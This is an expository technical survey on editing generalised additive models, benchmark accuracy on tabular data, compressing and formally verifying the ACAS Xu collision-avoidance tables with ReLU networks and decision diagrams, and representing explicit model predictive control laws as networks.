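A purely additive model consists entirely of its curves, so a person can correct it by redrawing one. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for doing this on screen. Users select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, interpolate across it or set it to zero. They can also make it monotone, and the program then finds the monotone curve that changes the scores least, giving more weight to bins with more people. The program immediately shows the effect on accuracy, overall and for subgroups, and records every edit so that users can undo it.

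The curves in these examples are staircases from boosted trees, but editing would work in the same way with values at breakpoints.

A physician on the team used the program on a model that predicts whether children in hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 26,564 patients. Predicted risk had a peak at a body temperature of about 96°F, which has no physiological explanation, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. Risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

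The physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure even though many such readings are measurement errors. This may cause more false alarms, which the physician considered safer than missed cases.

The team also edited a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, based on 14,199 patients. The table lists the three main changes.

| Pattern in the original model | Edit |
|---|---|
| Risk drops sharply after age 100 | Raise it to the level of slightly younger patients |
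| Risk jumps between ages 86 and 87 | Interpolate linearly from 81 to 87 |
| Asthma lowers the risk | Set the effect of asthma to zero |

The first edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample. Two of the 28 had survived, but the edited model wrongly classified them as likely to die, which reduced accuracy by 0.0004. Wang and colleagues do not report how the other edits affected accuracy.

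This very small loss is weak evidence that the edit was harmless, and it could not have shown that the edit was beneficial. The sample came from the training data, which contain the pattern the physicians distrusted. Few patients are over 100, so even a bad edit would hardly affect overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as secondary and argue that the real test is how an edited model performs in use, which they planned to study with the sepsis model in a large hospital.

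An edit to an additive model is confined to a range of one input, but applies across all values of the others. Raising the risk after age 100 changes the prediction for everyone over 100, whatever their other characteristics, while changing one vertex value in a triangulation affects only the surrounding cells. The effects of the edit are still much easier to predict than those of changing a weight in an ordinary neural network. A later section describes repair methods for such networks. The program also warns about side effects, and in this case it showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

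People who can edit a model's curves may still disagree about what the curves should look like. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment that gave applicants with almost no debt lower scores than those with a little more. Five found this plausible, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still raised the scores, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not do so without consulting a finance expert.

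### Accuracy on tabular benchmarks

Most evidence on how much accuracy additive models lose comes from benchmarks of tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column an input. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully selected data sets with about 700 to 150,000 rows. It rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The third column gives ratings for combinations of several tuned versions of each model. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error was than the tuned combination's.

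| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and combined | Gap to best error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, an elaborate multilayer network | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Plain multilayer network | 1067 | 1334 | 10.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

After tuning, boosted trees would be expected to beat the EBM on about 80% of data sets, and the plain network, which used ReLU or a similar function in its hidden units, would be expected to beat it on about 56%. With default settings, the EBM was clearly ahead of the plain network and about level with LightGBM. The EBM therefore performs at most slightly worse than an ordinary ReLU network, but considerably worse than the best network designs. RealMLP, the highest-rated of these, uses a smooth activation function, so it is not piecewise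 linear.

Elo ratings count wins but ignore their margins, which are often small. On a credit-risk data set with 150,000 rows, the tuned EBM had an AUC of 0.865, the same as the plain network and just below LightGBM's 0.867. A linear model reached 0.841, so the EBM's curves closed nearly all of the gap between the linear model and LightGBM. On data about employees' access to company resources, where every input is a category, the EBM reached only 0.842, slightly below a linear model's 0.851 and well below the 0.883 of CatBoost, another boosted-tree method.

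These EBMs could include pairwise terms, so a purely additive model would probably have done somewhat worse. The benchmark also has no additive model with straight segments and fixed breakpoints. Such a model's accuracy would probably fall between that of the linear model and the EBM on most data sets, perhaps close to the EBM where effects are gradual.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews published comparisons on real tabular data. It finds that GAMs lose only a modest amount of predictive performance relative to neural networks in many applications, and that they hold up particularly well on smaller data sets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed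 best on the regression tasks.

The most accurate model available has since moved further ahead of the EBM. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena leaderboard as of June 2026, with Elo ratings of 1272 for the EBM, 1433 for LightGBM, 1513 for RealMLP and 1673 for TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 is a network pretrained on many other data sets that takes a new training table as part of its input and predicts without further fitting. Its lead over the EBM corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. The gap between the EBM and LightGBM is smaller than in 2025, but this does not show that EBMs improved, because Elo ratings depend on which models take part.

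*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 data sets. It found that pretrained networks did well on tables with up to 100,000 rows, but that trees and conventionally trained networks did better on larger tables and when predicting for new groups, such as hospitals not in the training data. The tests did not include additive models.

### Correlated inputs and causes

The main objection to interpreting these curves is that the data may not determine them. Suppose two thermometers in the same room always give the same reading, so that x₁ = x₂ in every training example. The formulas 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ then give identical predictions, but x₂ has no effect in the first formula, a positive effect in the second and a negative effect in the third.

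The correlation does not need to be perfect. If each reading has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the mean squared difference between 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ is 0.02, or 0.5% of the variance of 2x₁. With noisy data, telling the two formulas apart can take a very large sample. The same problem arises whenever a curve in one input almost equals a sum of curves in others, even if the inputs are not linearly related.

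A penalty on large values makes the fit unique, but the choice among the formulas then depends on the penalty rather than the data. Penalizing the squares of the slopes, for example, favours x₁ + x₂ because it divides the effect equally. The formulas give different predictions once the correlation breaks down. If the second thermometer fails and reads 0 while the first reads 1, the three formulas give 2, 1 and 3.

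Correlation between inputs also matters for editing. A modeller who sees the falling curve in 3x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are thermometer readings, may reasonably consider it absurd and delete it. When both thermometers read 1, this changes the prediction from the correct 2 to 3. Deleting the curve for a sensitive input such as gender may leave much of its influence in place, because other inputs are correlated with it. If the modeller then refits the model, the curves for those inputs can absorb even more of that influence.

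Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different fitting algorithms can produce different or even contradictory additive models with equal accuracy. Models that used only a few inputs could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. Chang and colleagues considered tree-based GAMs the most trustworthy overall. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) explores tailoring the choice among equally good models to the individual user. Tailoring may help people understand the model they see, but it does not make that model's curves truer than those of the others.

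Even a curve that the data determine precisely may not show a cause. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma died less often, probably because they received earlier and more intensive care, which was not among the inputs. The curve correctly described patients treated in that way, but using it to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. *FlagGAM* (2026), which builds additive models from simple rules, similarly warns users not to treat the learned thresholds as causal or diagnostic without checking them against expert knowledge.

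ReLU networks learn from the same correlations and are no better at identifying causes. The additive model at least made the asthma effect visible, so physicians could question it. But its clear curves can make an arbitrary way of dividing an effect between inputs look like a discovery. Refitting the model on resampled data and comparing the curves can reveal some of this ambiguity. Learning the effect of changing an input requires an experiment or causal assumptions that the fitted model does not contain.

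## A collision-avoidance table and its neural-network compression

The engineers behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, had already computed the function they wanted, so they did not have to estimate it from data as in the regression problems above. But the table that stored it was too large for the computers certified for use in aircraft. Researchers have since compressed such tables into small ReLU networks and exact decision diagrams.

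ACAS Xu belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family. Once a second, its horizontal logic issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

### A table of advisory costs

The advisory depends on seven inputs. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of grid values for each.

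| Input | Grid values |
|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 10 |
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 41 |
| Direction of the intruder | 39 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the drone's | 39 |
| Drone's speed | 12 |
| Intruder's speed | 12 |
| Previous advisory | 5, each with its own table |

Multiplying the first six numbers gives about 90 million states per table, or 449 million across all five tables. For each state, the table stores the expected cost of every advisory. Engineers computed these costs in advance by dynamic programming, using a probabilistic model of how an encounter may develop. The costs balance the risk of a collision against the disruption of unnecessary alerts. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

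Sensor readings rarely fall on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. The deployed table is therefore piecewise constant. The five costs stay the same throughout the box-shaped cell around each grid point and jump at its borders. The partition is explicit and fixed in advance, but the function is discontinuous and has zero slope inside every cell. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the original tables as interpolating between grid points, but Boniol and colleagues and the team that first trained networks on the table both report nearest-point lookup.

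### 45 networks in place of 2 gigabytes

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a table with 120 million states, for which dynamic programming had produced hundreds of gigabytes of costs. Removing grid points where the costs varied smoothly made the table 180 times smaller, but it still took more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues estimated that less than 120 MB would suit older avionics, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

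The first attempt to compress the table used decision trees, which divide the input space into boxes with constant costs. Even with 100 MB of storage, the trees' best advisory differed from the table's in over 6% of states. A single ReLU network with about 600,000 parameters differed in only 2% and took 2.4 MB. But it was 50 times slower than the table, and with up to 30 intruder aircraft, the system may need hundreds of evaluations a second.

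Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. This makes the partition explicit in those two inputs and implicit in the five that each network receives. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and five outputs, which estimate the costs. (The versions that other researchers later tested have 50 units per layer.) Only one network runs for each state, so the system was 3% faster than the table, while total memory stayed at about 2.4 MB.

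The table was difficult for a network to learn because the best two advisories often have similar costs, so a small error can reverse their order. A network trained with ordinary squared error reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Penalizing errors more heavily when they could change the order raised this to 90–94%.

The table also contains jumps. To stop alerts from ending too early, it adds a penalty of about 15 or more to "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet. This creates a sharp-edged band of high costs. The continuous network fitted the band badly, and its errors spread to other states. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with an explicit formula, which improved the fit even outside the band.

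They then simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at about the same altitude.

| Representation | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alert issued | Turn direction reversed | Alert interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
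| Final set of 45 networks | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

In 10 million encounters, the final networks had about 21 fewer near collisions than the table, a difference that could be due to chance. Julian and colleagues think the networks sometimes do better because they interpolate smoothly between grid points. But they compared the networks with a table that used nearest-point lookup rather than interpolation, so any such benefit may come from interpolation in general.

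### Proving rules about a ReLU network

Simulations cannot show that a network behaves correctly for every input. A program can check a lookup table cell by cell, but an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within other linear limits. If the output limits describe a forbidden output, a "no" answer proves that the network never produces it from those inputs.

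The proof converts a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 0 if all three parts of the clause are false and 1 otherwise. A network can add the results for n clauses, and the sum reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A general polynomial-time method for verifying ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP, in polynomial time, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

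This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that exploits this by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its input and its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time. Only if the same unit keeps needing repair does the solver split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.

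For example, suppose the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether the output can be at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. Starting with every variable at 0, Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5 and the first unit's output to match. That unit's input is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which forces x to be 0.5 and the second unit's input to be −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, which is correct for a negative input, so the solver has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting on any unit.

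Reluplex also uses the limits on each variable to work out which units must be on or off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. Even so, Reluplex took a total of 110 hours of computation to prove one rule for 41 of the networks. It uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a result.

Verification has since become much faster. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, report that a newer verifier could settle four of the ten ACAS Xu rules within ten minutes per case, though another still took 1.7 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to bound a network's outputs and splits the problem where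 the bounds are too loose. Rounding is still a difficulty, and the organizers tightened their rules for 2026 because one tool could prove a property while another produced a counterexample that broke it only within the permitted numerical tolerance.

Jia and Rinard round each input to the nearest point of the table's grid before passing it to the network, which avoids analysing the ReLU units. The network's output is then constant in each cell, as in a lookup table, so a program can verify any rule by running the network once per cell. On a simplified version of the system with 860,672 states, this took 0.4 seconds for a small network and 0.9 seconds for a larger one. One rule involved only 60 states, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. A conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check the same rule on the larger network.

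Rounding keeps the network small but loses the smooth interpolation that Julian and colleagues considered an advantage. Jia and Rinard had to train their own networks because the developers could not release the original training data for regulatory reasons.

### Near collisions in the closed loop

Checking rules about a single advisory is not enough to prove that the system prevents collisions, because each turn changes the next second's inputs and possibly the next advisory. A safety proof has to follow the aircraft and the networks together. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under the favourable assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

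Bak and Tran also rounded the state before running the networks, to multiples of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Their program started from near collisions and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have issued the required advisory. If this led back to a state in which the intruder was still out of range, the program had found a near collision that the system failed to prevent. They then replayed the encounter on the original networks, without rounding.

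The search found failures within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow drone, and the drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way. A wider range might fix this. In a second, more worrying failure, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two angles describe the same direction, but they are very different numbers as network inputs.

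Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Checking 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a near collision.

Random testing would have missed many of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 led to a near collision, compared with 0.07 when the aircraft started at different altitudes. All the failures in these tests involved drones much slower than those in the worst cases the backward search found.

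These results show that the networks are unsafe, but they do not show that compression is the cause, because Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the original table. The table might also fail when a fast intruder meets a slow drone.

### An exact diagram of the table

Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without changing any advisory. They used binary decision diagrams, which store a function of yes-or-no variables as a flowchart. For example, "(x and y) or (y and z)" is true when y is true and at least one of x and z is true, so a diagram can test y first and stop if it is false. Otherwise it tests x, and it tests z only if x is false. When two branches would continue in the same way, both lead to a single stored copy of the continuation.

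Each state becomes a list of 30 bits, with four to six bits for each input. Boniol and colleagues chose a code in which neighbouring grid values differ by a single bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many branches can be shared. Reordering the tests also reduced the diagram for one previous advisory from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The bits for vertical-separation time came last in the order, which suggests that this input has relatively little influence on the advisory. Boniol and colleagues infer that it may not have been the best input for dividing the work among 45 networks.

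| Representation, for one previous advisory | Memory | Advisories identical to the table's | Stores costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 944 MB | Yes | Yes |
| Nine networks | 0.5 MB | No | Approximately |
| Networks plus stored exceptions | At least 65 MB | Yes | Not for every state |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Yes | No |

The five diagrams together take about 12 MB, well below the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues thought older avionics could handle. Much of the saving comes from dropping the costs. Recording one of five advisories takes only three bits, so a plain list of advisories would take only about 34 MB per table. Each diagram is 12 to 19 times smaller than that list.

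The diagrams are also fast. On a BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average and a network took 514. On a desktop computer, a diagram took 0.5 microseconds on average, a network 1.6, and the table 123.

A diagram with hundreds of thousands of nodes is too large for a person to read, but a program can use it to answer questions exactly. To test a rule, the program combines the diagram with a second one for the states the rule covers and a third for the advisories it forbids. If no state satisfies all three, the rule holds at every grid point. Otherwise, the program returns a state that breaks the rule. For a rule about continuous inputs, the check must also include grid points just outside the rule's range if inputs inside the range round to them, as Jia and Rinard's definition does.

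Boniol and colleagues argue that diagrams can also express rules that compare two inputs, while network verifiers typically work with a separate range for each input. Their example is the rule that a slower intruder approaching from behind should lead to "clear of conflict", which holds in all five tables. The advantage is limited because "the intruder is slower" is a linear inequality, which Reluplex can already handle, and the 2026 competition's new file format supports such comparisons.

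### Where the networks disagree with the tables

Boniol and colleagues also compared the tables with five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory.

| Network | Agreement where the table says "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table says to turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

The overall agreement rate can be misleading because most states need no manoeuvre. A network can match the table in almost every state and still be unreliable when a collision threatens.

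However, the networks were probably not trained on the tables of Boniol and colleagues. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and the nine vertical-separation times that Katz and colleagues list, but the Boniol tables have ten such times. They also have 449 million states, nearly four times the 120 million in the table of Julian and colleagues. The networks come from an early prototype, while Boniol and colleagues describe their tables as the certified logic used in operation. The disagreement between the networks and the tables therefore probably reflects changes between versions as well as compression errors.

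The adjustments made during training do not fully explain the gap either. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty on "clear of conflict" from the training data, so a network's raw output can differ from the table wherever the penalty applies. But the penalty applies only when the previous advisory was a turn, so it does not affect Network 1, which is for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Network 1 still agreed with the table least often on turns.

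Julian and colleagues' figure of 90% to 94% for turn advisories, measured on the table used for training, is better evidence of how much compression itself changes the advisories. But it comes from their single large network, and the small ones may have done worse. Even at 94%, about one turn advisory in 17 would change.

One remedy is to store the cases the network gets wrong in a small table and check it before using the network. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explored how to compress the original collision-avoidance tables in a way that regulators could certify, and Pagetti (2023) describes the stored exceptions as a backup where the networks reproduce those tables poorly. Each exception changes the output locally without changing the network's weights.

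Christensen and colleagues tested this method on simplified open-source systems. For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks were right in 99.65% of states, and the whole system took 4.8 MB. For vertical manoeuvres, the networks were right in 97.77% of states and took 1.4 MB, but storing the remaining states took 221 MB. A more compact file format would reduce the total to an estimated 20 MB. The guarantee covers only grid points, so the system has to round its inputs and again loses smooth interpolation.

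### Rules that the reference tables break

Katz and colleagues had written ten rules to check whether the networks behaved sensibly. Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to test the tables against these rules.

| Rule | Result for the networks | Previous advisories for which the table breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" costs less than a set limit | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
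| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | Broken by 35, proved for 1 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | None |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | None |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | Weak right, strong right |
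| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out for 1 | Weak left, weak right |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Broken by 1 | None |
| Three other rules | Each proved for 1 | None |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several rules proved for networks do not hold for the reference tables. This is a problem for anyone who treats the table as the definition of correct behaviour, but the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The first two rules concern costs, which the diagrams do not store, so the tests on the diagrams must have differed from those on the networks.

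For the intruder approaching from the left, Katz and colleagues tested only the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". Both that network and its table obey the rule. The tables for "weak right" and "strong right" break it, but Katz and colleagues did not test the corresponding networks. They also did not prove the rule about strong turns, because Reluplex ran out of time. So apart from the two rules about costs, no network provably obeys a rule that its own table breaks.

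After a "weak left" advisory with large vertical separation, the table obeys the rule and the network breaks it. Katz and colleagues had already found in 2017 that this network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain it. A later section describes a way to repair an ACAS Xu network without ordinary retraining.

When a table breaks a rule, the table or the rule may be wrong. Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of the second rule because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A similar tendency could explain why a table does not always switch from "weak right" to "strong right", but not why it sometimes switches away from "strong right". The "strong right" rule applies only at distances of 250 to 400 feet. At that range, aircraft at the same altitude are already in a near mid-air collision, so the choice of advisory may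 matter little. Engineers can use the exact diagram to find every violation, but they need knowledge of flight to decide whether to change the table or the rule.

### Several intruders and uncertain positions

With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the costs of each advisory across all of them. Suppose it adds them up, and that two intruders have these costs:

| Advisory | Intruder A | Intruder B | Total |
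|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Weak right | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clear of conflict | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The best advisory is "weak left" for A alone, "weak right" for B alone and "weak right" for both together. If the cost of "weak right" for A were 20 instead of 2, the best advisory for each intruder alone would not change, but the total for "weak right" would rise to 21, so the system should turn left. The decision diagrams cannot distinguish these two situations because they store only the best advisory for each intruder. Boniol and colleagues therefore limit their method to encounters with a single intruder.

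Sensor noise creates a similar problem. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu represents an uncertain measurement by several possible states and chooses the advisory with the best weighted average score. A diagram could be used to choose an advisory by a vote across these states, but that would ignore how much worse the wrong advisory would be in each state. The networks estimate the scores of all five advisories, so they can handle both tasks, though only approximately.

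Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the minimum costs would take about 15 additional bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. Costs also vary between neighbouring states with the same advisory, which leaves fewer identical branches to share. One possible saving is to handle large regions with a constant advisory separately, before consulting the diagram.

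## Predictive controllers stored as regions or as networks

ACAS Xu's engineers had to choose a grid for their tables, but for one common type of predictive controller, the control problem determines the partition.

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the system's state at every time step and uses a model to find the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective summed over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. It applies only the first action, then plans again from the next state. MPC was first widely used in slow processes such as chemical plants, where there is enough time between actions to solve an optimization problem. Small, fast devices often lack the time or the computing power, so explicit MPC solves the problem in advance for every possible state and stores the resulting rule, called the control law.

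### Why the best action is piecewise linear

Suppose an action u changes the state from x to x + u, where u must lie between −1 and 1. The horizon is one step and the cost is (x + u)² + u². The best action would be −x/2 without the limits on u, but the limits give the control law three regions.

| State | Best action | Active limit |
|---|---|---|
| x below −2 | 1 | u ≤ 1 |
| x between −2 and 2 | −x/2 | none |
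| x above 2 | −1 | u ≥ −1 |

The same reasoning works for any linear system with linear limits and a suitable quadratic cost. A limit is active if the best plan meets it exactly. Once we know which limits are active, the conditions for a minimum are linear equations in the plan and the state, so every planned action is a linear formula in the state plus a constant. This formula stays optimal as long as the plan respects the other limits and backing away from an active limit would not lower the cost. Both conditions are linear inequalities in the state, so each region is a polyhedron. According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024), Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos first noted this structure.

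A problem with m limits has 2^m possible sets of active limits, although most never occur. Solvers usually avoid trying them all by moving from each region to its neighbours, as *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2025) explains.

A longer horizon usually adds regions because more limits can become active. If the controller in the example plans two steps ahead, with the same cost at each step, the plan has five regions, with borders at ±5/3 and ±3. The borders at ±3 affect only the second action. The first action is −1 everywhere above 5/3, so a controller that stores only first actions still needs three formulas.

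### Storing the regions and finding the right one

The work of listing all the regions grows exponentially with both the number of state variables and the horizon, according to *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025). Engineers have therefore long considered explicit MPC practical only for small systems and short horizons.

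Silva and Silvestre (2026) challenge this view in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*. Their controller has six state variables and three actions, and it steers a spacecraft to a target about 2 km away.

| Horizon (steps) | Regions | Memory for whole plans | Memory for first actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,359 | 1.14 MB | 0.19 MB |
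| 11 | 13,332 | 11.8 MB | 1.08 MB |
| 16 | 25,774 | 33.0 MB | 2.07 MB |
| 51 | 122,498 | 500 MB | 9.85 MB |

The number of regions in the table grows much more slowly than exponentially. But all four horizons cover roughly the same 50-minute transfer, divided into shorter and shorter steps, so the table does not show the effect of predicting further into the future.

A program can find the current region with a search tree. Each level tests which side of a hyperplane the state is on, and the last level leads to the formula for the action. Silva and Silvestre's preferred 51-step controller plans only its first two actions freely and sets the rest to zero. It has 131,131 regions, but its tree has at most 21 levels, and a desktop computer finds the action in under 300 nanoseconds.

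They give this controller's size as 10.5 MB and conclude that it would fit in the 32 MB working memory of a small satellite's computer. However, storing 21 four-byte numbers for each region alone takes almost exactly 10.5 MB, so the figure appears to leave out the tree's hyperplanes.

### An exact network from two convex functions

Since the control law is continuous and piecewise linear, a ReLU network can represent it exactly. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) gives a specific size for such a network.

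They first write the law as the difference of two convex piecewise-linear functions, γ − η. In the one-step example, these can be

γ(x) = max(0, x/2 − 1) and η(x) = max(−1, x/2).

The control law's slope rises at x = 2 and falls at x = −2. The bend at x = 2 goes into γ and the bend at x = −2 into η.

Each convex function is the maximum of several linear formulas f₁, f₂, …, f_r. A network can compute it by keeping a running maximum. If mᵢ is the largest of the first i formulas, then

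mᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ₊₁(x) + ReLU(mᵢ − fᵢ₊₁(x)).

One unit per layer computes the ReLU term, and n more units copy the n state variables forward so the next layer can evaluate the next formula. Karg and Lucia scale the state variables to lie between 0 and 1, so the ReLU leaves these copies unchanged. The network therefore needs a width of n + 1 and a depth equal to the number of formulas. A controller with several actions needs two such networks for each action.

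A large control law still requires a large network under this construction. With four state variables, each layer has 30 weights and constants, and a convex function with 1,000 formulas would need 1,000 layers. Karg and Lucia themselves consider approximation the more promising use of networks.

They illustrated the theorem with an oscillator that has two state variables, a one-step horizon and five regions. Each convex function has three pieces, so they used two networks with three layers of three units. They trained the networks on 1,000 random points rather than calculating the weights from the formulas, and stopped when the largest error was below 0.001, which they counted as exact.

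Braniff and Tian (2025), in *YANNs*, calculate the weights directly. Their network uses step functions, which output 1 or 0, to test every inequality that defines a region. A ReLU unit for each region then adds up the region's q test results and subtracts q − 1, which gives 1 if all the tests succeed and 0 otherwise. The network uses these outputs to select the formula for the matching region. It computes the same function as the original table of regions and formulas, so it keeps the controller's guarantees, but it needs a unit for every inequality and every region.

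*In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka, 2020) explains that the conversion also works in the other direction. Any continuous piecewise-linear function, and so any ReLU network, can be written as a linear function of the solution to an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For a function γ − η, where γ and η are each the maximum of several linear formulas, the problem is to minimize z₁ − z₂, with z₁ at least every formula in γ and z₂ at most the negative of every formula in η. The solution is z₁ = γ and z₂ = −η, and their sum is the original function.

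### A shorter horizon's partition against a network

Karg and Lucia compared several approximations on two simulated systems, each with four state variables and one action. The first is two 1 kg masses joined to each other and to the walls by springs. The controller pushes one mass with a force of up to 0.5 newtons to bring both to rest. With a seven-step horizon, the problem has at least 70 limits and so about 10²¹ possible sets of active limits, but the controller has only 2,317 regions. The second is a pendulum on a cart, which the controller moves to keep the pole upright. With a ten-step horizon, this controller has 1,638 regions.

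The most informative baseline keeps the partition of a shorter-horizon controller and refits the linear formula in each region by least squares, using samples from the full-horizon controller. This allows a direct comparison between a predetermined partition and a trained ReLU network, because both approximate the same control law from the same data. The other approximations were cubic polynomials and networks with one or six hidden layers.

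In the table below, settling time is the average time over 10,000 runs to bring every state variable within 0.01 of zero, divided by the exact controller's time.

| System | Controller | Settling time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | Exact, 7 steps | 1 | 691.9 kB |
| Masses | Refitted 6-step partition | 1.020 | 431.8 kB |
| Masses | Refitted 3-step partition | 1.113 | 38.3 kB |
| Masses | Cubic polynomial | 1.407 | 2.00 kB |
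| Masses | Network, 6 layers of 6 units | 1.015 | 1.93 kB |
| Masses | Network, 1 layer of 43 units | 1.125 | 2.02 kB |
| Pendulum | Exact, 10 steps | 1 | 444.7 kB |
| Pendulum | Refitted 7-step partition | 1.897 | 191.5 kB |
| Pendulum | Refitted 6-step partition | 2.273 | 137.1 kB |
| Pendulum | Cubic polynomial | 2.276 | 2.00 kB |
| Pendulum | Network, 6 layers of 10 units | 1.038 | 4.77 kB |
| Pendulum | Network, 1 layer of 120 units | 1.060 | 5.63 kB |

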